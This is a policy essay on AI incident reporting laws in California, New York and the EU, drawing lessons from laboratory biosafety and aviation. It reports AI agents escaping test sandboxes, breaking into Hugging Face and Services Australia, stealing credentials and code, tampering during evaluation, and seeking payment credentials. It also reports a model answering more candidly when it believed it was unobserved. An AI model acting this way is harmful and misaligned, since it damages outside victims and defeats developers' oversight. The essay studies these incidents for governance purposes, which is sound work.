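Catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to satisfy. Agents that can escape from a test and break into a company could probably do worse elsewhere. But almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the damage it could do, and Arnold and Llerena consider the theft of some code a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. The laws also don't specify the baseline for measuring an increase in risk. The attack revealed a greater risk than people believed before July, but the increase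 may have been small relative to what OpenAI already knew from the agents' behaviour in May and June.

The developer is the first to decide whether an incident meets the conditions for reporting. If its lawyers conclude that one condition isn't met, it files nothing, and the state may never learn that the developer considered the question. Outsiders also can't check whether OpenAI sent California a report about Hugging Face, because the reports are confidential.

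California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly in its whistleblower protections than in its reporting rules. The whistleblower definition includes the theft of a model's weights even if the theft causes only property damage. The law can therefore protect an employee who works on the risk of an incident that the company would not have to report.

### Would EU law have caught it?

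The attack was probably reportable under the code of practice. The code explicitly includes cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches, and it does not require injuries or proof of deception. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its models to the attack, so its first report would have been due by 25 July. Its public announcement on 21 July would not have been enough, because it gave no date for the attack, and the code's list of required information starts with the start and end dates.

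The Act is less clear about cyberattacks. Its definition of a serious incident covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't list cyberattacks, and under the code's glossary, the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict. OpenAI could therefore argue that, whatever it agreed to in the code of practice, stealing credentials and code from a company is not a serious incident under the Act.

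The Act also excludes research and testing done before a model goes on the market. One of the models in the attack was a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exclusion would not cover it if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe. An attack by an unreleased model alone could more easily fall outside the Act. The code may still cover such an attack, because it applies to the "entire model lifecycle" and includes a developer's own use of its models, including versions without safeguards.

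Commentators disagree about which incidents the EU AI Act requires developers to report. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers the Hugging Face attack reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed a serious incident report, presumably about the same attack, but Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required it. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance from September 2025 doesn't settle the matter, because it covers a separate duty to report incidents with high-risk AI systems and expressly leaves out the duty that applies to general-purpose models.

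According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems". The AI Office did know about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

The AI Office can also ask questions without waiting for a report. It sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It asked OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack and Anthropic about its first three incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews. It had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. Lawyers dispute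 whether the Act covers these incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), so the requests may test that question too. By comparison, SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services review the reports it receives but gives it no power to demand more detail.

### Must a developer understand an incident before reporting it?

Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the state laws put investigation and reporting in the wrong order. A report is supposed to help the government find out whether a model deceived its developer or has become more dangerous, but under the fourth category, the developer must answer those questions before it knows whether a report is due.

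In the Hugging Face case, California's 15-day reporting period, counted from 20 July, ended on 4 August, but METR and Redwood Research did not publish their findings about the agents' tampering until 26 August. OpenAI may have known about the tampering sooner, but it could also have decided in good faith on 4 August that it had seen no deception. New York's "reasonable belief" standard would help only a little, because the developer must still believe that the incident meets every condition.

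US laboratories face a simpler test, under which they must report a suspected release of a select agent. The EU code's "reasonable likelihood" standard is closer to this than the state laws are, but it applies to whether the model was involved, and the company still has to judge how serious the incident was.

Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on how much the government could learn from a report. They suggest including events that are unexpected, that demonstrate advanced abilities in areas such as hacking or biology, or that expose a failure of safety or security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be required any longer. A company busy containing an incident could send a short notice first and the details later.

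A wider duty would bring in many trivial reports, as it has for laboratories. That seems reasonable when a report consists of a date and a paragraph, but it would be less reasonable if each report also required a 60-day investigation. Arnold and Llerena accept that the more demanding duties should have narrower triggers. They also want regulators to be able to adjust the rules as they learn which events matter. New York has partly provided for this by authorising its new office to write rules, including on what developers must report after a critical safety incident.

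Current laws require AI developers to report almost no near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts an event as an incident if it could have caused harm, even if it did not. Three of the four state categories require actual harm. The EU code defines near misses but requires companies to include them in reports only when they form a pattern connected to a serious incident. OpenAI therefore probably had no duty to report its near misses in the weeks before the attack.

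### Who has to search the records, and who tells the victim?

Shorter reporting deadlines would not have reduced the longest delays in 2026. Anthropic discovered in August that Claude had broken into an outside system in January, and a 72-hour limit would have started only at that discovery. The state laws set no schedule for searching old test records. The EU code goes further and commits signatories to monitor for incidents and to review police reports, news, social media and research papers. But those outside sources would have helped little with an intrusion the victim had not noticed.

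The state laws put some indirect pressure on developers to look for incidents. A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies incidents, and the state can fine it for not following that framework. In California and New York, it must also send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from its internal use of AI every three months, unless it has arranged another schedule. Illinois will require the same. These summaries might include an incident that isn't reportable on its own. California's and Illinois's laws allow officials to share incident reports with the federal government but do not list the summaries among the documents they may share. Arnold and Llerena find this puzzling, since the summaries may contain the information most relevant to national security.

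None of the rules in the table requires the developer to tell the victim. A company could report an intrusion to California on time without telling the owner of the damaged system. Data-protection laws may require a warning if an intrusion exposes personal information, but the agents in these incidents often took code, credentials or statistics. Arnold and Llerena suggest that relaxed reporting deadlines could apply to many incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. A relaxed deadline makes sense for a detailed report to a regulator, but not for a warning to the victim.

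### Do the laws cover governments' own AI programmes?

A government agency that trained a frontier model for itself would mostly fall outside these laws. New York and Illinois apply their duties to a "person", which both define as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental body. New York also exempts academic research at universities in the state and a state-backed computing consortium called Empire AI. SB 53 uses the word "person" without defining it.

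Companies that work for the US government get a partial exemption. All three states exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the definition of catastrophic risk, and two of the four categories depend on that definition. If a model escaped during a company's test for the Defense Department, the company might have to report it only if somebody was hurt. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so a secrecy clause might remove even that duty.

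The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a ministry or a company operates them. It would therefore not cover a model that a defence ministry built and kept for its own use. A developer that sells the same model to an army and to the public still has duties for the public version.

Governments have paid more attention to what their suppliers should tell them than to what they should disclose themselves. Wei and Heim note that two White House memoranda from 2024 required contractors to report serious AI incidents to federal agencies. The memoranda did not cover disclosures by the government, and the Trump administration replaced both in April 2025.

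None of these laws requires a government to disclose an incident in its own AI programme. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed its Mythos 5 incident anyway. A military programme that hid a similar incident, as the Soviet army hid the Sverdlovsk anthrax release, would not break any of these laws.

### What would the pending proposals change?

As of early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None is law, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would deal with incidents most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn of an escape without waiting for the company to report it. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which might give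 a victim such as Hugging Face a claim for damages.

The state laws already allow for a federal reporting system. If the federal rules are at least as strict as a state's own, that state can let developers follow the federal rules instead. New York would still require a copy of each report.

Australia is considering a law that would require developers to report incidents like the one at Services Australia. To improve on the American laws, it would need to make developers report incidents even when they cause no deaths or enormous damage, and contact the affected organisation directly.

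In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international "Manchester Compact". It would cover disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. The compact is only a plan for now, and Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

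### Does anyone have to tell another country?

OpenAI had documented the Services Australia intrusion by 12 August. If all the rules had been in force and had covered it, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York by 15 August, to the EU's AI Office by 17 August and to California by 27 August. None of the three would have had to pass the report on to Australia, and OpenAI could have met every deadline without contacting the agency whose website its agent had broken into.

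Officials are allowed to share some reports but don't have to. California and Illinois let them inform the federal government and various state bodies. New York's wording, "other governmental entities", may be broad enough to include foreign governments. Arnold and Llerena note that the EU's AI Act allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with other countries that have signed a confidentiality agreement. They urge the United States to use this provision, because the AI Office may soon know things about American developers that the US government does not.

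No treaty requires countries to report AI incidents as the International Health Regulations require them to report some disease outbreaks, and no international body has WHO's role. A United Nations advisory group called for a global reporting system in 2023, but Wei and Heim found in July 2025 that nobody had built one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor. It gathers cases from news reports, so it learns of an incident only after the public does.

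## Should incident reports be public, and should failures be punished?

The state AI laws keep developers' incident reports confidential, as US law has done with select agent reports since 2002. Supporters of confidentiality expect people to report more candidly when outsiders can't read the reports. Critics want other laboratories and companies to learn from each failure, and worry that a regulator can fail to act on a warning nobody else has seen. People in both fields also disagree about penalties, which may make an institution more careful or only more secretive.

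### What does the US statute keep secret?

The U.S. Code section *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins* bars federal agencies from releasing any notice of a theft, loss or release under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. An agency may withhold the parts of an inspection report that identify a laboratory only if it decides that publishing them would endanger public health or safety. It has no such discretion over notices, so it must refuse a request even for an old notice of a harmless spill.

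Congress passed the law the year after someone mailed anthrax spores to American politicians. A notice can reveal which laboratory holds which pathogen and how a sample went missing, and that information would help a thief.

The secrecy has limits. If a release outside containment threatens public health, the health secretary must alert the relevant authorities and, if necessary, the public. Congress receives a yearly summary, and two of its committees must be told of any theft, loss or release at a federal laboratory within 72 hours of its being reported. The ban applies to federal agencies, not state universities, and the Sunshine Project used state law to uncover the Texas A&M infections.

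Researchers have to work with incomplete records. When somebody requested the yearly reports to Congress in 2017, CDC found 38 pages and blacked out parts of them under this statute. Manheim and Lewis's *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* drew on such reports for 2003 to 2015. They complain that the reports don't show where or when the events happened, or clearly separate research accidents from those in diagnostic laboratories. Sixteen of the 71 entries in their catalogue therefore name no institution. Some of these may be duplicates, since the catalogue lists Texas A&M's *Brucella* infection alongside several *Brucella* infections at unnamed institutions from about the same years.

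The regulator decides who may study accidents at the laboratories it oversees. CDC officials could read the full reports when they counted the infections from 2004 to 2010. According to GAO's *Biological Laboratories* (2010), the select agent programme has also sponsored studies that used reports with the names removed.

Repealing the ban would solve only part of the problem, because most American laboratories don't work with select agents. *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed To Reduce Risk* says the United States has no standard system for tracking incidents, even in high-containment laboratories, so laboratories probably repeat one another's mistakes.

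### Does confidentiality make people more candid?

Two microbiologists died in 2000 after catching the bacterium *Neisseria meningitidis* at work. Investigators then found 14 earlier laboratory infections with the same bacterium that nobody had reported, eight of them fatal. GAO thinks the two might have lived if laboratories had known about the earlier cases. The example supports making incident reports public, because other laboratories needed the information. It can also support protecting people who report incidents, because fear of the consequences may be why there was no report to publish.

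There is better evidence that breaking a promise of confidentiality does harm. After courts forced the release of reports from a voluntary aviation safety programme, four major American airlines withdrew from it, though they later rejoined. CDC faced a similar risk when details it had sent to Congress about a laboratory reached the press, and it now removes the names before sending such details.

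The American nuclear industry keeps reports from the public but shares them among its members. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every nuclear utility joined within months. Plants send it 3,000 to 4,000 of their more serious reports a year, and it circulates the lessons over a private network. Sharing the reports addresses the complaint that secrecy stops others from learning, but the institute doesn't publish plants' safety scores, so people living near a plant can't see them. The arrangement also didn't prevent a serious lapse at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where corrosion had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the lid of the reactor vessel by 2002.

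Publishing incident reports doesn't have to stop people from making them. The University of Texas Medical Branch has kept a public database of all potential exposures in its research laboratories since 2002, according to *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025). This is only one institution, and it chose to be open, so reluctant ones might behave differently. Still, its example weakens the argument that laboratories can report accidents only in secret.

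### How much should AI developers publish?

On 25 July 2026, four days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". He had asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* (2026). He had also asked for $100 million of computing power to build defences. Delangue called the attack the first by an autonomous agent, which would mean defenders had no earlier case to learn from. OpenAI's August report only partly met his request for details, because it left out the instructions the company had given its agents.

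Wei and Heim distinguish information about security weaknesses, which can help attackers if published, from information about safety hazards, which other developers need in order to learn. The Hugging Face attack involved both, since the agents exploited unknown software flaws and OpenAI's staff let a test continue after a warning. A company can withhold a flaw until it is fixed and still publish what its staff knew and when.

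Arnold and Llerena suggest that laws could let developers anonymise and combine their reports. They point out that a company volunteering information attracts more scrutiny than one that stays quiet, and anonymity would reduce that disadvantage. They also want public debate where possible, because outside experts, and employees of OpenAI and its competitors, asked many of the most useful questions about the attack.

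Anonymity is hard to achieve when there are so few AI developers. GAO warns that it fails in small groups, or when the details of an event reveal who reported it. Anybody who follows the news could name the company whose agents escaped from a test and broke into a model-sharing platform. Other developers would learn very little from a summary vague enough to hide the company. Combined reports would work better for near misses, if several developers have enough similar ones to group.

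### Punishing the accident and punishing the cover-up

A regulator can penalise an institution for causing an accident, for hiding it, or both. The two penalties can work against each other. Texas A&M, which later paid $1 million, would have revealed other violations by reporting its *Brucella* infection.

Suppose that an honest report would cost a laboratory a $100,000 fine for the underlying violation, and that a hidden accident has a one in ten chance of coming out. A laboratory that cares only about money will report if the fine is less than a tenth of what it would pay when caught. The total penalty for a hidden accident must therefore exceed $1 million, of which $900,000 punishes the hiding. That is twice what the U.S. Code allows for a single violation by an institution. If the chance of discovery falls to one in 100, the total must exceed $10 million. But if the regulator waives the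 fine for those who report, even a small penalty for hiding makes honesty cheaper. (It can't waive the bad publicity.)

Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business, worries about AI developers for this reason. In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, he told Buie-Moltz that the worst outcome would be for companies to hide vulnerabilities because reporting them "would automatically trigger punitive actions or unwarranted shutdowns". Two days after OpenAI's admission, members of Congress had introduced a bill that would give officials emergency powers to intervene in certain powerful AI systems. Laseter's objection to automatic sanctions leaves room for punishing a company that conceals an incident.

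His colleague Chris Parker compares the problem to product recalls. A manufacturer may discover a defect that neither its customers nor the regulator can see, so it needs both a reason to disclose it and a credible threat of punishment if it doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because a carmaker can usually replace a faulty part, while an AI system may behave differently in each new setting.

The history of car recalls also shows why the threat matters. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers took advantage of unclear rules on which safety documents they had to hand over, denied that defects existed, and gave regulators misleading answers. One manufacturer later recalled its cars for the same faults the regulator had identified.

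Compulsory reporting also has some measurable benefits. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that consumers' complaints of identity theft fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there didn't report breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. The threat of exposure may have made companies more careful.

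#### Do lawsuits stop companies keeping records?

Developers face punishment from lawsuits as well as from regulators. Sean McGregor founded the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that a company that records how its product hurt somebody may have to give that record to the victim's lawyers. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a case about social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting. McGregor thinks such cases discourage the companies that best understand AI failures from documenting them. Many of these companies instead collect bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm.

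McGregor offers no figures, and the detailed accounts that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 show that the risk of lawsuits doesn't always stop a company from publishing. He recommends that companies have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the company's liability. This might make the products safer, but it would leave injured people with less evidence.

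Medicine has tried a narrower protection. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, 29 US states have passed "I'm sorry" laws, which require doctors and hospitals to tell patients about errors and stop courts from treating an apology as proof of fault. If a developer's AI agent entered someone else's system, an equivalent law could require the developer to warn the system's owner and prevent the owner from using the warning to prove fault in court. The owner could still sue on other evidence.

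Criminal cases can also delay publication, as the prosecution in Birmingham did with Shooter's report.

### Does leniency bring in more reports?

Laboratory staff and safety experts often say that people would report more incidents if they didn't fear punishment. The HHS inspector general surveyed 21 institutions, and 11 suggested making reporting non-punitive. But some of the institutions that feared the consequences of reporting were worried about their reputation, which immunity from fines wouldn't protect. An expert panel convened by CDC also blamed fear of punishment for the lack of data on laboratory infections, according to CIDRAP News' *Experts say US needs better tracking of lab accidents* (2012).

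These are opinions about what people would do. Nobody has tested them in American select agent laboratories because, as *Improving U.S. Biosafety and Biosecurity* notes, those laboratories have no anonymous, voluntary and non-punitive reporting system.

Snyder and colleagues propose a "just culture", an idea from aviation that treats most mistakes as a chance to fix a problem but still punishes misconduct. A regulator would first help a laboratory correct its mistakes, then penalize it if it refused, delayed or kept failing. Reporting would not protect anyone guilty of negligence or deliberate misconduct. The exception for negligence could undermine the promise of protection, because a worker who has just spilled a culture may not know whether an investigator will call the spill careless.

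Canada's regulator already tries cooperation before enforcement. Its inspectors also compare a laboratory's internal incident log with the reports it has sent in, according to Balbontin and colleagues. But the effect of this approach on reporting is hard to measure. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* states that nobody can estimate how many incidents go unreported, and that no other country has a comparable national system.

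#### Aviation's confidential scheme

In December 1974 an airliner's crew misunderstood their instructions on the approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. That crew told their company, but the company had no way to warn other airlines, according to NASA (2021).

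The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting scheme but received few reports in the first months. Pilots who reported were confessing to the agency that could punish them. The FAA therefore handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power over pilots. NASA's version, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, opened in April 1976.

A pilot, controller or mechanic sends NASA a report. Analysts may contact the reporter for more detail, then remove the names of people, airlines and airports. They destroy the part of the original that identifies the reporter, so no court can obtain it. The FAA may not use the report to punish the reporter unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation another way, the reporter may still avoid a penalty. NASA says the conditions include sending the report within ten days and having had no violation in the previous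 five years.

The table compares this scheme with others described by GAO and by Wei and Heim. The 2023 figure comes from AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*.

| Scheme | Who receives the reports? | Protection for the reporter | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | NASA | NASA removes names; FAA waives some penalties | 3,791 reports in 1981, 50,000 in 2008, over 100,000 in 2023 |
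| Veterans' hospitals, internal | The hospital's safety manager | Confidential; no immunity for crimes or intentionally unsafe acts | 300 reports in 2000, 108,000 in 2008 |
| Veterans' hospitals, external | NASA | NASA removes names | About one report for every 1,000 internal ones |
| Nuclear power | The plant | No confidentiality within the plant | About 400,000 reports a year |
| Railways | NASA | Confidential | 23 of about 800 companies joined |

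Reports to the aviation scheme rose about 13-fold from 1981 to 2008, but leniency alone can't explain the increase. The scheme already offered leniency in the early years, and it later made reporting easier and encouraged more groups of workers to report. GAO cites research suggesting that pilots would not report without immunity. Yet a 1994 review found that many pilots knew little about the scheme or its immunity, even though the scheme had received 34,000 reports in 1990. The contrast between the FAA's version and NASA's is more persuasive evidence, though the FAA tried its own for only a few months.

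The hospitals' experience suggests that an independent recipient isn't always necessary. Staff could report to NASA, but they sent nearly all their reports to their own hospital. Managers had explained the system in small meetings and let doctors and nurses help investigate the causes, so staff could see that reports led to fixes rather than punishment. Some hospitals gave a plate of cookies for the best report of the month. Nuclear workers also report in large numbers under their own names. People seem to need confidence that a report won't be used against them, and an outside agency can provide it when their employer can't.

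### Would this work for a few competing AI developers?

The aviation scheme mostly protects individuals, and there are enough pilots for one to remain anonymous, but a report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies. A developer also has more to fear from investors and customers than from a $1 million fine, so a promise to waive the fine might not persuade it to report.

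Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would voluntarily join a reporting scheme. Competition already makes them reluctant to share details of their models and training data. Unions help run some of the FAA's other reporting programmes, but hardly exist at AI companies. A close relationship between developers and their regulator might also make the regulator too sympathetic. The railway scheme copied aviation's and had NASA's help, but most companies never joined, and some of those that did eventually left because they thought it ineffective.

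The nuclear institute is a closer model for a small industry. Its members know that a disaster at one plant could ruin them all, and an expelled plant would face higher insurance costs and more attention from the regulator. AI developers would need comparable reasons to stay in such an institute. Otherwise, a company could leave as soon as it had something embarrassing to report.

Aviation's lenient, confidential scheme collects reports of hazards and near misses, but the National Transportation Safety Board still investigates accidents separately. Under a similar arrangement, the Hugging Face attack would have been fully investigated, and OpenAI's staff could have reported the warnings of May and June in confidence. Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems both encourage learning and hold people responsible, so a government that wants both may need two systems.

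### Who protects staff who report over their employer's head?

An employee may know about an incident that the institution has decided not to report. Under the select agent rules, laboratory workers must tell their institution's responsible official, and that official or a deputy must send the form to the government, according to HHS OIG. If the official does nothing, the worker cannot use the form to report the incident directly. One institution in the survey suggested assuring staff that they would risk their jobs only by concealing an incident, but that helps only if the employer wants to know about incidents. The University of Chicago accepts anonymous reports, though these too go to the university.

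American workers can complain to the workplace safety regulator, and the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids employers to punish them for it. A worker who is punished anyway has only 30 days to file a complaint about the punishment. The Act doesn't directly cover employees of state universities, although some states give them similar protection. Aviation workers have a simpler route, because they can write to NASA without going through a manager.

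At AI developers, California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general or a federal authority if they reasonably believe the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

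The law's protection is narrow. An engineer who runs tests but has no responsibility for safety may not qualify. An employee who wanted to warn Services Australia about the Medicare intrusion would have had trouble calling it a catastrophic risk, and the agency is not among the authorities listed in the law. Anthropic has allowed its staff to share confidential information with METR's investigators, but that permission came from the company and applies to one investigation.

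## How far are AI developers like laboratories?

*Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on governing AI systems while they are in use, draws on three other fields, including aviation, and concludes that none matches AI closely. It cites a similar conclusion about nuclear power, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Biosafety doesn't match AI closely either, but several people have found the comparison useful.

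### Who has compared them?

Some of the earliest comparisons appeared on online forums, where people interested in AI risk were looking for safety standards to copy. Rose Hadshar based *An overview of standards in biosafety and biosecurity* on about 40 hours of reading and expert interviews in 2023. In the full text, *Overview of standards in biosafety and biorisk*, she was about 75% confident that the same body sometimes both funds research and judges its safety. WHO did both in 1978, when it helped pay for Henry Bedson's smallpox research and inspected his laboratory. An AI developer that investigates its own incident has an even clearer conflict of interest.

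The most detailed comparison, *Catching bugs* (Anderson-Samways and Acharya, 2023), recommended the US select agent programme as a partial model for licensing the riskiest AI research, mainly because the programme regulates research as well as finished products. The paper then called the idea that a model might cause harm during training "more speculative". The 2026 incidents have strengthened its argument because they happened in training and testing.

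Those incidents also brought the comparison into newspapers. In the Washington Examiner's *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* (2026), Joe Borelli, a former New York City politician, called them AI's own "lab leaks" and asked for mandatory incident reports.

The virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) satirizes the year's events in *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn't Throw Bioweapons* by retelling them as if the AI companies were virology laboratories. Lab 1's virus infects a competitor and later the government of Australia. Labs 3 and 4 then announce leaks, while an imaginary member of the public keeps asking why nobody outside the laboratories is in charge. Rasmussen contrasts this with real virology, which she says is regulated "at the institutional, local, federal, and sometimes international level".

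Rasmussen is right that American select agent laboratories face far more regulation than AI developers. But she makes virology sound more uniformly regulated than it is, because a privately funded American laboratory can work with some dangerous microbes without being subject to either of the main federal reporting rules. She also has a stake in the argument. In *Going Places*, an essay for the group Biosafety Now, Simon Wain-Hobson criticises a 2024 paper by her and 77 others and complains that scientists loathe regulation. Matt Ridley took the opposite view to Rasmussen's in *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* (2023), writing that there was "almost no debate" about regulating high-risk virology while the world panicked about AI. That complaint is out of date in the United States, which has since restricted funding for such research.

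GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, published in 2026, calls for a central registry of "AI-bio" incidents and near misses. The registry would record accidents in biological work that uses AI, such as an infection in an automated laboratory. It would not cover AI escapes, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's servers.

### Detection

A laboratory infection often makes somebody ill, and the patient may see a doctor who doesn't work for the laboratory. This is how the SARS infections in Singapore and Taipei were discovered. The first patient is also usually a staff member, who has a personal reason to want a diagnosis.

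When an AI agent copies a company's files, the originals stay in place and nobody falls ill, nor are the developer's staff harmed, so the copying may go unnoticed. Neither of the two victims that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything, and nor had Services Australia. According to Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), Hugging Face did notice the attack on it, and reported it to local police before knowing whose agents were responsible.

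The contrast is weaker for mild infections, which people often mistake for influenza or never notice. But a developer can watch everything its agents do, an advantage no laboratory has. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so an effective live monitor could have interrupted them. Anthropic accepted that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. An OpenAI employee told Booth that the company carefully monitored agents on its internal coding platform but ran models under test on a separate system without monitoring by default.

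AI developers should have a stricter duty to disclose incidents than laboratories do. They should have to tell victims directly, because victims may have no other way of finding out. They should also have to look for incidents, because a law that covers only the incidents they happen to discover would give them a reason to monitor less.

### Evidence

R. A. Shooter's team never established how smallpox virus reached Janet Parker, because nothing had recorded what passed through the air duct. AI developers usually have a transcript of what each agent did and what it wrote while deciding, so Anthropic was still able to find its January incident in August.

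A developer can even repeat part of the event, as Anthropic did when it reran its models from edited transcripts. Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to test newer models. In one of them Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Laboratories rarely know how often a given mistake leads to an infection, and they can't ethically find out by experiment. (Anthropic warns that results from a simulation may not carry over to the real world.)

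Transcripts can mislead too. When Anthropic questioned Mythos 5 after the incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if told that no outside observer would see its answers. Its explanations alone would give investigators a poor account of the incident.

The bigger problem is that the developer owns the transcripts. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and they needed OpenAI's permission to do so. A victim may hold some evidence, as a hospital holds a patient's specimens. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI admits its autonomous AI models also compromised credentials on other platforms*. But that record covers what the agents did to Hugging Face, not what OpenAI's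 staff knew beforehand.

AI developers should have a different reporting duty from laboratories, not just a stricter one. A developer's first report can be short, because the evidence will still exist a month later if the developer keeps it. In exchange, the law could forbid the developer to delete the transcripts and give an independent investigator the right to read them. A laboratory has less evidence to preserve, so it makes sense to press it for a fuller account while people's memories are fresh.

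### Triggers

The select agent rules make it fairly easy to decide whether to report an accident. The laboratory checks whether the pathogen is on the list, and whether it got past a barrier or anyone was exposed to it.

Even in biology the list has gaps. Anderson-Samways and Acharya consider it the weak point of the American programme because a newly engineered pathogen won't be on it. They prefer Canada's system, which also lists especially sensitive microbes, but these account for only 0.2% of the laboratory work it regulates. Canada also requires research laboratories to explain how they will control the risks of experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous.

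A list would work even less well for AI. A list of dangerous models would not separate incidents from ordinary use, since GPT-5.6 is a commercial product and a version of it also took part in the Hugging Face attack. A list of dangerous acts would include only those somebody had thought of in advance. Anthropic's models encountered, by accident, a hacking exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted bounds. Anthropic runs extensive tests before it releases a model, but it had never tested that situation.

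The barrier is easier to copy. Rules could require a developer to report whenever a model acts on a system that nobody had authorised it to use, regardless of the damage or the model's apparent motives. The developer would first have to write down which systems the model may use. Anthropic had not done this in the tests that went wrong, where none of the instructions specified which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

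The drawback is the number of reports. An OpenAI employee told Booth that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company and that models had previously escaped from sandboxes, the sealed environments used for tests. The day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that it had shut down another internal model for the same reason. Regulators could ask for an individual report when a model reaches somebody else's system, and a periodic summary when it escapes a sandbox but stays within the company.

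This would be a broader trigger than the one in the state laws, though New York nearly adopted something similar. Alex Bores, who sponsored the state's RAISE Act, says the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the attack. He blames lobbying by OpenAI and others for the narrower text the governor signed.

### Spread

Closing a laboratory doesn't stop a virus that has already left it. The student infected at the Beijing institute in 2004 started a chain of seven more infections, most of them in people she had never met.

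The AI agents of 2026 depended on computers that the developer or its partners could switch off. OpenAI stopped the tests behind the Hugging Face attack and cut their network access by 20 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the unreleased model that had done most of the damage. Four days later it found and shut down another version from the same family, so even a developer may need time to find every copy.

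Switching off the agents did not always remove what they had left behind. According to OpenAI, on 19 July a different unreleased model found keys and code that earlier agents had stored on an internal server, and used them to regain administrator access. The software package that Claude published also had effects beyond the test. One of the 15 systems that ran it belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network. Both cases are closer to contamination than to infection, because the keys and the package did not make copies of the model.

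An AI escape would resemble a viral one much more closely if a model copied its own weights to outside computers and kept running there. It would need to buy or steal computing power, or persuade somebody to provide it. Anthropic found that Claude had not tried to copy itself out in the three incidents it disclosed in July. But Mythos 5 did look for cryptocurrency and try payment credentials to get a phone number, which it needed to open an email account. It failed, but a model that succeeded might rent a server in the same way. A thief who took the weights could also put a model beyond its developer's reach.

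For now, the case for alerting every government within 24 hours is weaker for AI incidents than for smallpox, so the duty to notify other countries can be looser. The duty to warn victims should remain strict, because a stolen password still works after the agent has stopped. If a developer loses control of a model's weights, the 24-hour deadline would be appropriate even if nobody has been hurt. The state laws are wrong to make the theft of weights reportable only after a death or injury.

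### Oversight

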